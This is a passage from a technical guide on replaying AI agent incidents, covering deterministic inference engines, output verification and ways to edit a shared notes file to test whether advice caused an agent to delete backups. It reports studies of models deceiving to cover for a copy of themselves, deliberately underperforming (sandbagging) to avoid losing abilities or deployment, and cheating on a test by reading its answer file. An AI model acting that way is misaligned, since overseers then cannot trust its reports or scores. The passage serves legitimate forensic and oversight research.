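If rounding keeps agent 7's reruns from matching its original run, an operator who controls the server can make it round the same way every time, usually by giving up some speed. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this option.

### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else the server is processing. In the earlier example of 256 + 1 + 1, it would either always split the sum between cores and get 258, or never split it and get 256. Either choice makes the sum repeatable, even though 256 is wrong.

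*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that always splitting the sum adds an unnecessary step when the server is busy, while never splitting it leaves a core idle when the server is quiet.

Three operations in a language model need batch-invariant kernels. The first is normalization, which rescales the numbers that represent a token. The common version, RMSNorm, sums the squares of those numbers, and a batch-invariant kernel does this in the same order for every token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) timed two such kernels against SGLang's ordinary one. A Python version took up to seven times as long, and Thinking Machines Lab's was up to 50% slower.

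Matrix multiplication multiplies a token's numbers by the model's weights and adds up the products, working in blocks called tiles. Ordinary software chooses the tile size to suit the batch, and with small batches it often splits each long sum between cores (split-K). The batch-invariant version keeps the tile size fixed and doesn't use split-K. On one multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, Gond and colleagues measured up to 527 trillion operations per second with NVIDIA's library and 194 trillion with Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel, a drop of 63%. Some of that gap could probably be closed, because the slower kernel also didn't use several newer GPU features.

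In attention, the model combines stored results from all the earlier tokens in the context. When few requests are running, ordinary kernels divide those tokens between cores (split-KV). A batch-invariant kernel can divide them the same way every time or, more simply, not divide them. Zhao and colleagues found that turning off split-KV while the model was writing lowered throughput by 15–41% when prompts varied in length, but by only 1–9% when they were similar in length. Agents at different stages of their episodes have contexts of very different lengths, so their slowdown may be closer to the 15–41% range.

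All requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one request that needs determinism slows down the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the total fell to 415. Deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 incoming requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 per second.

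### Current support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues tested whether these modes removed the mismatches they had found under the default settings. They used vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU programming language Triton. The table shows how many comparisons matched to the last bit.

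| Model, software and attention kernel | Batch | Prompt in pieces | Reading or writing | Cached beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM, either kernel | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
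| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The setup in the third row could mislead an operator. Llama's scores there didn't depend on the batch, so sending one request 1,000 times would probably produce 1,000 identical answers. But when the server processed its own earlier output as input, as it does in any replay that starts mid-episode, the scores matched those from the original generation at only 3 of 384 positions.

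Gemma had mismatches in every category. Some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. With FA3, the longest context in the batch determines whether the kernel has to apply that limit, which changes the tiles. Qin and colleagues say such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, and many would not change a token. But an operator who depends on determinism should test the exact combination of model, software version and attention kernel, including when the server reads its own output.

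The operator also has to repeat the test when any kernel changes. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined published GPU kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 that process batches, 19 gave results that depended on the batch. One of these calculated the number of splits from the batch size. Such a kernel can pass an ordinary correctness test, which accepts any answer that is close enough, even if the answer is not always the same.

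### Writing fast and checking afterwards

LLM-42, a January 2026 system built on SGLang, avoids most of the special kernels. Most ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same, though the order may change between sizes. LLM-42 therefore lets the batch size vary while the model generates text, then checks the output in a batch of fixed size.

1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other requests' prompts, which makes the first token repeatable.
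2. It writes the next tokens at full speed, in batches of whatever size the load produces. These tokens are only candidates.
3. After a set number of candidates, the model reads them back in a batch of fixed size and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
4. The server keeps the candidates up to the first disagreement, adds the token from the check at that point, and discards the rest.
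5. It replaces the stored intermediate results for the accepted text with those from the check, because the originals may contain different rounding. Then it goes back to step 2.

Suppose agent 7's candidate tokens are "delete the old backups", but the check produces "oldest" after "delete the". The server keeps "delete the", adds "oldest" and discards "old backups". Users receive only checked tokens. Each check adds at least one token, so the server always makes progress.

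Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In Gond and colleagues' tests, extra token generation came to 6.8% with 32 tokens per check and 46.4% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs of tokens from several requests together.

LLM-42's main advantage is that the operator can choose which requests to check. In the test with eleven requests, one of which needed determinism, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. An operator could turn on checking only for agents that can delete data.

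However, LLM-42 can't yet reuse cached text from one turn to the next, because it adds numbers in a different order when reading text than when writing it. This is a serious drawback for agents. In the earlier 40-step example, the server would have to process all 820,000 tokens in the 40 requests, even though only 40,000 are new.

### Padding every batch to the same size

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps the batch size fixed from the start. It relies on position invariance, which means that reordering the requests in a batch only reorders the results. If *Fₙ(X)* is a kernel's result for a batch *X* of *n* requests, and *P* reorders the requests, then *Fₙ(PX) = PFₙ(X)*. Batch invariance is stricter because a request's result must also stay the same when *n* changes.

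CoRun is built on vLLM and works as follows:

1. It reads each prompt by itself, at its natural length, so other requests can't affect the calculation.
2. It writes in batches with a fixed number of places, 256 in the tests, and fills any empty places with dummy tokens.
3. It turns off split-KV during writing and combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order, because the usual versions of these two operations are not position-invariant.
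4. It gives each request its own stream of random numbers, so the request draws the same numbers wherever it is in the batch.

Zhao and colleagues timed one writing step for 32 requests. It took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary vLLM, 88.4 in batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. Over whole workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in batch-invariant mode. This advantage depends on having many simultaneous requests. With only one request running, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant mode when it padded the batch to more than 64 places.

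An investigator who runs 100 continuations of each arm at once could in principle fill most of the 256 places, although some would be empty while agents waited for their tools.

Zhao and colleagues support the claim that CoRun is deterministic with a mathematical argument and a fairly small test. They ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first separately and then together, and all the tokens and their probabilities matched. But each answer was at most eight tokens long, and agent 7 might write thousands of tokens before it deletes anything. Confidence in longer runs therefore depends mostly on the argument, which assumes that every kernel has the required property.

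Zhao and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed determinism. It discarded 18% of its candidate tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Gond and colleagues, however, found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, even with every request checked. They used a different baseline and timed only Llama 3.1 8B. On this evidence, LLM-42 makes the most sense when few requests need checking and may be a poor choice for mixture-of-experts models.

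### Determinism for the whole engine

Repeatable kernels don't help if the software around them gives them different inputs. That software, called the inference engine, schedules requests, divides up prompts and manages the cache. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues defined determinism for the engine as a whole. With the model and deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must receive identical scores, to the last bit, at every position that both runs reach. If one run stops early, its output must match the beginning of the other's. The definition doesn't mention batches or caches, so it applies however the engine uses them.

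They built an engine, Vosti, to meet this definition. It chooses its kernels and tile sizes at startup, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to load. Every result stored in its cache must also equal what the model would compute by reading the same text from the beginning with an empty cache. This rule holds at the start because nothing is stored yet, and a machine-checked proof shows that each step of the engine preserves it. If agent 7 had run on Vosti, an investigator replaying the episode three weeks later with an empty cache should get the same scores as the original run.

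A separate program checked the kernels. Both proofs still assume that some components work correctly, including the compiler and the GPU itself. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. The definition covers only repeatability, so an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang. The table gives the main speed results.

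| System | Models timed | GPUs | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 24–36% lower than ordinary SGLang |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Not stated | Up to 74% lower than ordinary vLLM |
| LLM-42 | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 2% lower than ordinary SGLang when one request in eleven is deterministic |
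| CoRun | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Not stated | 15–324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| Vosti | Llama and Gemma models | H200 | 1.36–3.19 times that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode when writing |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, workloads and software versions differ. A small investigation may not need any of the newer systems. The operator can turn off batching and process one request at a time, which would be far too slow for a busy service but may be acceptable for a few hundred continuations. Prompt chunking and caching would still have to stay the same.

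CoRun and Vosti also don't guarantee the same results on different hardware or with different kernels, so an operator who wants to reproduce an episode next year has to keep the log, the software, and access to the same type of GPU.

### What an investigator can do with a hosted model

Some providers accept a seed and return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the version of their system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 documentation in which OpenAI describes both features but promises only "mostly consistent" output. The fingerprint is useful mainly as a warning that the two arms may not be comparable if it changes between them. Even when it stays the same, the text can still vary with the batch.

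Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to reproduce calls to a model hosted by another company, using a temperature of 1.0 and a seed that the service supported only on a best-effort basis. They re-sent three recorded requests unchanged, and none of the four resulting pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls and both complete episodes came out identical.

If the calls are treated as independent, the calculation used for replay certificates shows that 34 successes out of 34 support a rate of at least about 90%, while zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The test also can't show why the hosted calls differed. The service returned no fingerprint and may have ignored the seed, which would make every call a new random draw. The result is a good reason to test a hosted service before relying on it, but it is weak evidence about hosted services in general.

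Only these four pairs, out of 56 calls, could be compared, because the requests in the other 52 no longer matched a recorded one. An investigator who wants to measure repeatability should therefore re-send the logged requests one by one, since rerunning the whole episode may yield only one usable comparison.

Paying for dedicated hardware would keep other customers' requests out of the batch. The customer's own parallel requests could still change the batch size, and the provider might still use ordinary kernels. Before buying it, the investigator should ask whether the provider supports a deterministic mode and will keep the software version fixed.

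The remaining option is to ask the model's developer to run the replay, since the developer can choose the kernels, the hardware and the random draws. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's account, so they should at least ask for both the unedited and the edited reruns.

### Checking outputs without exact repetition

DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, can check whether a given model and settings produced a text, even when the numerical results of inference don't repeat exactly. An investigator could use it to test whether a local copy of agent 7's model matches the one that ran during the incident.

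As in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of server setups, a trusted copy of the model scores the logged text, and the checker recreates the original random amounts from the seed. Instead of only counting matching tokens, it measures how far the logged token's total (its score plus the random amount) falls short of the highest total at each position:

gap = (highest score + *T* × its random amount) − (logged token's score + *T* × its random amount)

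*T* is the temperature, and "highest score" means the score of the token with the highest total. The gap is zero if that token is also the logged one. Suppose the logged token is "delete", with a total of 21.30, and the checker gets a total of 21.32 for "list". Rounding could easily explain this gap of 0.02. If the total for "list" were 24.30, the gap would be 3, which would suggest a different model, seed or setting.

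The checker first measures the gaps between trusted setups, such as different types of GPU, to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It then averages over many tokens, because one token is rarely enough to identify a change. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Compressing only the stored attention results to eight bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version of the check couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the trusted setups included different GPUs.

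If the seed is missing, the checker can measure how probable the logged tokens were under the trusted model. Detecting some changes, such as compression, then takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature. Both versions of the check require the model's scores, so for a closed model only the developer can normally run them. If the check passed, the investigator would learn that agent 7's replay is using the right model, but nothing about the note.

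### What repeatable calls add to a replay

If the model's answers are repeatable, an unedited rerun tests everything else. Suppose agent 7's original episode ran on a deterministic server and the rerun first differs at step 6. If the request at step 6 contains a different file list, the restoration is probably at fault. If the requests are identical, the model or server has changed. On an ordinary server, the investigator might have attributed either difference to rounding. Other people who use the same log, snapshot, seeds and server setup should also get the same continuations word for word.

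Reruns will match the original run only if the operator was using the deterministic setup before the incident. Suppose in the earlier rounding example the server got 258 during the incident, so agent 7 deleted the backups. If the investigator now switches to kernels that always add from left to right, the server will get 256 and agent 7 will list the backups in every rerun.

A deletion soon after the fork point might still match. Gond and colleagues compared answers from an ordinary busy server with answers to the same requests run one at a time, and found that hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference.

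Determinism doesn't measure the effect of an edit either. Suppose the unedited run always ends in deletion and the run without the note never does. However often the investigator repeats the two runs, they still give only one result for each version. If agent 7 deletes the backups half the time without the note, as in the earlier made-up example, a single edited run has an even chance of ending without deletion and making the note look decisive. Changing an irrelevant sentence might have flipped the outcome too.

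A better approach is to keep the original temperature and give each continuation its own seed, which both LLM-42 and CoRun support. The investigator then gets many different continuations that others can reproduce. The number needed depends on the size of the effect and is the same whichever kernels are used.

Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default goal, because a language model defines a range of possible outputs and a single fixed answer doesn't show how often the others occur. They report that tests based on deterministic runs underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous outputs. An investigator who works at temperature 0 could make the same mistake. If agent 7 deletes backups in 3 of 100 sampled continuations, its one temperature-0 run will probably not delete them, and both the note and the alert will look harmless.

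The objection is much weaker against deterministic servers themselves, because a deterministic server can still sample with 100 different seeds. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They prefer distributional reproducibility, meaning that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. This is also the property that matters for the distributional question about agent 7, and word-for-word repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for that property.

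Their concern does apply if agent 7 originally ran at temperature 0 on an ordinary server. Its behavior could then vary only because of numerical noise, and a deterministic server would remove that variation. To estimate how often such an agent deletes backups in deployment, the investigator would have to run at least some of the continuations on ordinary kernels under a realistic load.

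## Removing the shared input without changing anything else

Once the restored episode has passed its checks, the investigator changes what agent 7 reads. Any edit will change more than one thing. For example, removing agent 3's advice from the notes file also shortens the file, moves up the text that followed the advice, and may leave a gap that agent 7 can detect. The investigator has to choose an edit that fits the hypothesis and then work out what else it changes.

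### Ways to edit the note

Suppose the newest entry in the notes file is "Agent 3: The disk filled up again. Old backups are safe to clear. Log rotation is still on." Older entries by other agents follow it. The table shows five possible edits.

| Edit | Hypothesis it tests | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence about backups | The advice made deletion more likely | Length of the file, position of the text below |
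| Replace that sentence with neutral text of equal length | The same | Adds new content, which may have its own effect |
| Keep the advice but name another author | The advice worked because agent 3 gave it | The apparent authority of the whole entry |
| Remove agent 3's whole entry | Something in the entry mattered | Also removes the news about the disk and the logs |
| Empty the file | Something in the file mattered | An empty shared file may look suspicious |

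Removing only the sentence about backups is the most direct test of contagion, and its side effects are small. The text after it moves up by a few tokens, which can change how the server groups additions and therefore how the results are rounded.

Replacing the shared input with a neutral sentence of the same token length avoids shifting the positions of later tokens. "The backups ran on time last night" is a poor choice because it still mentions backups and may suggest that newer copies exist. "The new dashboard loads much faster" is safer. Even that sentence might affect the agent, so the investigator should try several replacements.

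Changing the start of the note from "Agent 3" to "Operations team" tests only whether the author mattered. If agent 7 deletes the backups just as often, the note could still be the cause, because its advice may have had its full effect under both names. The result would help the operator decide whether to limit how much agents trust each other or to check the advice itself.

The last two edits are harder to interpret. Agent 3's entry also records that the disk has filled up before, which might lead agent 7 to look for a more drastic fix. An empty file might make agent 7 suspect that data has already gone missing and keep the backups for that reason.

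The investigator should make any edit in the restored file as well as in the tool result, because agent 7 may reopen the file. The file's size, date and version number should also not reveal the edit.

### Four classes of edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort edits to an agent's history into four classes:

- Healed history repairs an error or substitutes a correct history. Agent 3's sentence might become "Old backups must be kept."
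- A provenance swap attributes the same words to a different source.
- Placebo or length-matched history replaces the original with inert or idealized text of the same length.
- Counterfactual injection inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none. The investigator could insert agent 3's advice into the episode of an agent that never opened the notes file.

Correcting the note is different from removing it. The corrected note, "Old backups must be kept", is a warning, so agent 7 might delete the backups less often than if it had read nothing about them. Comparing runs with the original and corrected notes would show whether a correct note would have protected the backups, but it could exaggerate the harm done by the original.

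Idealized replacement text can also influence the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues in which models played a repeated game that rewards cooperation. Replacing most of the history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The old history may have discouraged cooperation, so removing it could explain part of the increase, but the invented records also gave the model an example to follow.

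Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, but have not run, an experiment that would separate some of these effects. It includes a history matched in tokens and turns, and a pair of histories that differ only in the stated source.

### The same words from a different source

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested a provenance swap on math and logic problems. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept the problems where the model failed to correct it. Then they added an identical copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. In every condition, including one with no added copy, they asked the model to check its reasoning.

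The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one external label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

However, adding a copy also repeats the claim and sets it apart from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues tested both effects on the math problems with one model, Qwen2.5-72B. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the copy apart with brackets, a prefix or a tag, but no role label, raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%. The memory block raised it to 70.0%. An investigator who moved agent 3's advice into a separate message could therefore mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of the source.

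In a separate test, the model adopted a false claim from the memory block 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when it was instructed to treat the memory as true. If agent 7's system prompt includes an instruction to rely on the notes file, both arms need to keep that instruction.

These results don't show how often a different author would change what an agent does. Chen and colleagues counted explicit rejections, and the accuracy of the final answers did not change significantly. Renaming agent 3 inside a tool result is also a smaller change than moving text from the model's reasoning to a user message.

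*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to agent 7's. The researchers work on what they call model forensics, which means trying to establish why a model took a worrying action. In one of their test environments, a model takes an easy math test and reads a notes file. In that file, an earlier instance of the same model has written that it replaced the original questions so that nobody could assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. After the test, the model has to report whether it noticed anything suspicious, and the researchers counted "no" as deception.

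They investigated DeepSeek R1 0528 as follows.

1. They checked that R1 understood the question. When the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently knew that the file was relevant.
2. They read R1's reasoning and found that it often argued that, as the same model, it should act consistently with the earlier instance.
3. They changed the culprit to a whistleblowing developer. R1's deception rate fell from 46.9% to 7.4%, a sixfold drop. The other models' rates fell by half at most.
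4. They tested whether R1 simply trusted its own notes more. It expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs with the earlier instance and 16.6% with the developer, which is too small a difference to explain the drop.

This is good evidence that the source mattered to R1, but weaker evidence about why, because a report would expose a human employee in one version and a copy of the model in the other. R1 also deceived much less often when the researchers removed one line from the note, "I hope you understand why I did this." Agents 3 and 7 are copies of one model, so they could show a similar effect, and changing the author's name is worth a separate arm.

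### Text left over from the note

If the fork point comes after agent 7 first reads the note, the agent's reasoning, summaries and memory may still contain the advice after the investigator removes the sentence. An earlier fork point avoids this because the agent has not yet reasoned about the note.

To measure the influence of such reasoning, Singh and colleagues left the note unchanged but resampled any sentence in which R1 appealed to the identity of the note's author. The deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, a smaller drop than when they changed the source in the note. The written reasoning therefore seems to account for part of the effect, and some of that part could remain if someone removed only the note from the context.

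Searching for the word "backups" won't find all the reasoning that the note influenced. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still steered the model toward the hinted answer. Similarly, Agent 7 might have written "I'll start with large files that nobody needs" because of the note.

Scrubbing a later context properly takes several steps:

1. Use the log to find every point at which agent 7 received the advice, including quotations in other agents' messages.
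2. Remove the advice from the context, the memory and the notes file.
3. Create any later summaries again from the edited text.
4. Remove or regenerate the reasoning that agent 7 wrote after it first received the advice.

The recorded commands are harder to deal with. If agent 7 listed the backups by age right after reading the note, the edited history contains that command without the likely reason for it. The agent may infer from the command that it had already decided to clear backups. If the investigator also regenerates the commands and restores the disk to match, this is equivalent to forking before the agent read the note. Forking there from the start is simpler, so scrubbing makes sense only if no earlier state can be restored.

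### Direct and total effects

Forking the episode before agent 7 reads the note measures the note's total effect on the agent, including effects through its plans and its changes to the disk. Shah's tool has separate operations for replacing a tool result and for editing the history. Both keep the steps before the edit as recorded, and the model decides every later step anew. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that also replaces one step and re-executes all later ones.

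Editing only the text at a later fork point measures the effect of what the agent is shown, given the world as it already is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect.

Suppose agent 7 always moves the oldest backups into a folder called "expired" after reading the note, and never does so otherwise. The investigator forks after this step and tries all four combinations. The deletion rates are made up.

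| What agent 7 is shown | With the folder | Without the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the context | 80% | 75% |
| Note and its traces removed | 70% | 50% |

If *p(h, s)* is the deletion rate for history *h* and disk state *s*, with 1 for "as after reading the note" and 0 for "as without it", the total effect splits into two parts:

*p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 0) = [*p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 1)] + [*p*(0, 1) − *p*(0, 0)]

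The total effect is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. With the folder in place, the direct effect is 80 − 70 = 10 points, and the other 20 come through the disk. Without the folder, the direct effect is 75 − 50 = 25 points, and the other 5 come through the disk. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the folder makes deletion more likely even without the note, so the note adds less once the folder exists. An investigator who reports a direct effect therefore has to state which version of the disk it applies to.

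Pairing a clean history with an altered disk is also artificial. Agent 7 would find a folder of "expired" backups that nothing in its context explains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such combinations off-support, meaning they don't normally occur. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues warn about them in the title of a related paper, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

Changes to the world can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when the experimenters reset the code to a correct state before each bug, but 36.5% when the agents continued from code that contained their earlier changes.

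In a narrower design, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, edit only the context before a single decision, keep everything else before it fixed, and compare samples of the next action. They argue that rerunning the whole task is expensive and that later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. The comparison measures the edit's direct effect on one action, so, like any test that resamples a single decision, it can miss a deletion several steps later.

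To find out whether the note caused the deletion, the investigator needs the total effect, because any plan or folder that resulted from the note is part of its influence. The direct effect is useful when other agents have read the note but not yet deleted anything, because it indicates whether removing the advice from their contexts would stop them.

### Whether to rerun the other agents

Agent 7 may also have received the advice indirectly. Suppose agent 5 read the note, cleared its own backups, then sent agent 7 the message "Cleared my old backups, no problems." If the investigator removes the note but keeps this message, agent 7 still receives similar advice.

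The choice of what to do with such messages determines what the comparison measures:

| Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Edit agent 7's copy of the note and keep the other agents' messages as recorded | The effect of agent 7's own reading, given what the others wrote |
| Also remove messages that derive from the note | The effect of all the advice that reached agent 7 from the note, if the senders would otherwise have written nothing |
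| Remove the note for every agent and rerun those that it could have influenced | The note's total effect on agent 7 and on the group |

The first design takes the least compute. With 100 continuations in each arm, it needs 200 continuations of agent 7, while rerunning all twelve agents would need 2,400. But recorded messages can stop making sense after an edit. Agent 7 might ask agent 5 a question that it didn't ask in the original run, so the log would contain no answer. A recorded message might also refer to something that agent 7 did in the original run but not in the replay.

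The second design requires guessing what the senders would have done without the note. Agent 5 might have sent no message, or it might have cleared its backups because of the alert and sent the same message.

Rerunning the agents replaces that guess with an experiment, but the investigator has to restore all of them to states that are consistent with each other. Timing also matters, because agent 7 may act before or after agent 5's message arrives. The log can reduce the work, because a message can stay as recorded if its sender had not yet received the advice by any route and nothing else the sender had received would have changed.

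In some reruns, another agent may write the same advice in the notes file, since all twelve received the alert. The investigator should leave that new note in place when testing whether *agent 3's* note made a difference, because it is part of what might have happened without the original. Blocking all such notes tests the broader claim that advice of this kind made a difference. If agent 3 restarts from a point before it wrote the note, the investigator should block the entry, because agent 3 might write the same thing again.

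### When an edit makes the behavior disappear

In a study of four environments, Singh and colleagues called changing the prompt or the environment "by far our most effective method" for testing explanations. A related paper, *Model Incrimination*, follows the same procedure in six environments. The researchers read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. But Singh and colleagues also found three ways an edit can mislead.

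An edit may not have the intended effect on the model. In one environment, a model reads that it will lose abilities and won't be deployed if it scores above 50% on a math test. R1 deliberately scored low, or sandbagged, in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted a low score. Adding a sentence that the goal was to measure its maximum ability reduced sandbagging only to 34.9%, because R1 often acknowledged the sentence and then argued for scoring low anyway.

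An edit can also introduce a new influence on the model's behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated in a number-guessing test by reading the file that contained the answer. When researchers presented the test as a casual game, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also reasoned more often as if it were solving a hacking puzzle, which probably encouraged cheating and hid part of the edit's effect.

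Finally, a strong influence can hide a weaker one. While improving an email to investors, Kimi K2.5 discovered that the company's technology was used to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed this in 65% of runs, and in 59% when the researchers changed the country to Sweden. After they removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The alert could hide the note's influence on agent 7 in the same way. Repeating both arms with a milder alert might reveal that influence, although the result would apply to an agent under less pressure.

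#### The dispute over o3

The sandbagging experiment led to a dispute about how much such edits can show. Singh and colleagues designed two sets of changes to remove R1's confusion about what the user wanted. One removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed," made the documentation longer, and marked the passage about the consequences as for developers only. The other moved that passage into a list of changes, shown as text the user had removed from the model's view. Together, the changes reduced R1's sandbagging to 4.2% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%. The researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all the behavior in both models, though they were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

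A critic responded that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehavior disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The critic also cited other experiments in which confusion did not seem to explain o3's behavior, and warned that models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted the misbehavior. An investigation that relied on these edits could therefore have missed a model that was trying to get deployed.

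The researchers replied that they had developed the changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 once, rather than searching through dozens of edits. The changes targeted confusion, and none told the model not to sandbag. The researchers acknowledged that a model might read the developers-only comment as such an instruction. They also admitted that they had not investigated o3 rigorously and should have discussed the conflicting results or left o3 out.

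The reply convincingly answers the charge of searching for a favorable result, but it doesn't establish what the edits changed. Removing a sentence about deployment could also affect a model with the goal of being deployed, so the motive behind o3's sandbagging remains open.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case where Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool became corrupted. The behavior disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work. The model may have been confused before the change, or it may just have followed the new instruction.

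Agent 7's case is easier in one respect, because the investigator can test whether a particular sentence mattered by removing it, while a model's confusion can only be changed indirectly. But trying many edits until one works would be just as misleading here.

*CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible for a failure if *any* of several proposed corrections leads to success. This rule is more reasonable for finding a repair than for finding a cause, because a run can succeed by chance after an edit that has no effect. Suppose agent 7 leaves the backups alone in 20% of runs even with the note in place. If the investigator tries five edits that have no effect, with one run each, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will appear to prevent the deletion.

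#### Safeguards

Before starting, the investigator should write down the edits to make, the outcome to measure and the number of runs. If the edits need trial and error, the investigator can develop them on another episode, much as Singh and colleagues developed theirs on R1 before trying them on o3. The final account should include every edit the investigator tried on agent 7, including those that made no difference.

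A control edit tests whether *any* change to the file would have had the same effect. In agent 7's case, the investigator could remove "Log rotation is still on" and leave the advice about backups in place. If deletions become just as rare as they do when the advice is removed, changing the file at all may matter more than the advice. The control has to run under the same conditions as the main edit, but REFLECT, a method Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, runs its control edits at temperature 0.2 and its main edit at temperature 0.

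It also helps to remove the same advice with several different edits. If deletions become rarer both when the sentence is missing and when either of two neutral sentences replaces it, the drop is probably not a side effect of one particular wording. Reading some of the continuations can reveal other problems, such as agent 7 wondering why part of the file is missing.

A more demanding test is to predict the effects of new edits. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that investigates unexpected behavior by editing prompts. They judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do in related situations. In their example, if misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

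Agent 7 might be clearing whatever another agent has called safe to clear. If so, changing the note to recommend clearing old installation files instead of the backups should make it delete those files more often. If it still deletes the backups, this explanation is probably wrong, even if removing the original sentence made deletions rarer.

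## Running both versions forward and estimating the effect

Once the edit is ready, the investigator runs agent 7 many times from the fork point, both with and without agent 3's sentence, and counts how often it deletes the backups in each version. Using the logged outcome instead of new runs with the sentence would halve the computation, but it could make an ineffective edit look effective.

### Why the log can't serve as the control

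The log holds a single run, which the investigator picked because it went badly. If the agent behaves well some of the time, a second run will sometimes turn out better even without an edit.

*Repair or Resample?* measured how often rerunning a web task without edits changed the outcome, using three multi-agent systems at temperature 0. Of 536 failed runs, 6.90% succeeded within three attempts when the researchers restarted the task. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Anyone who had edited those 54 runs and compared the results only with the original logs would have blamed the edit for failures that also happen without it.

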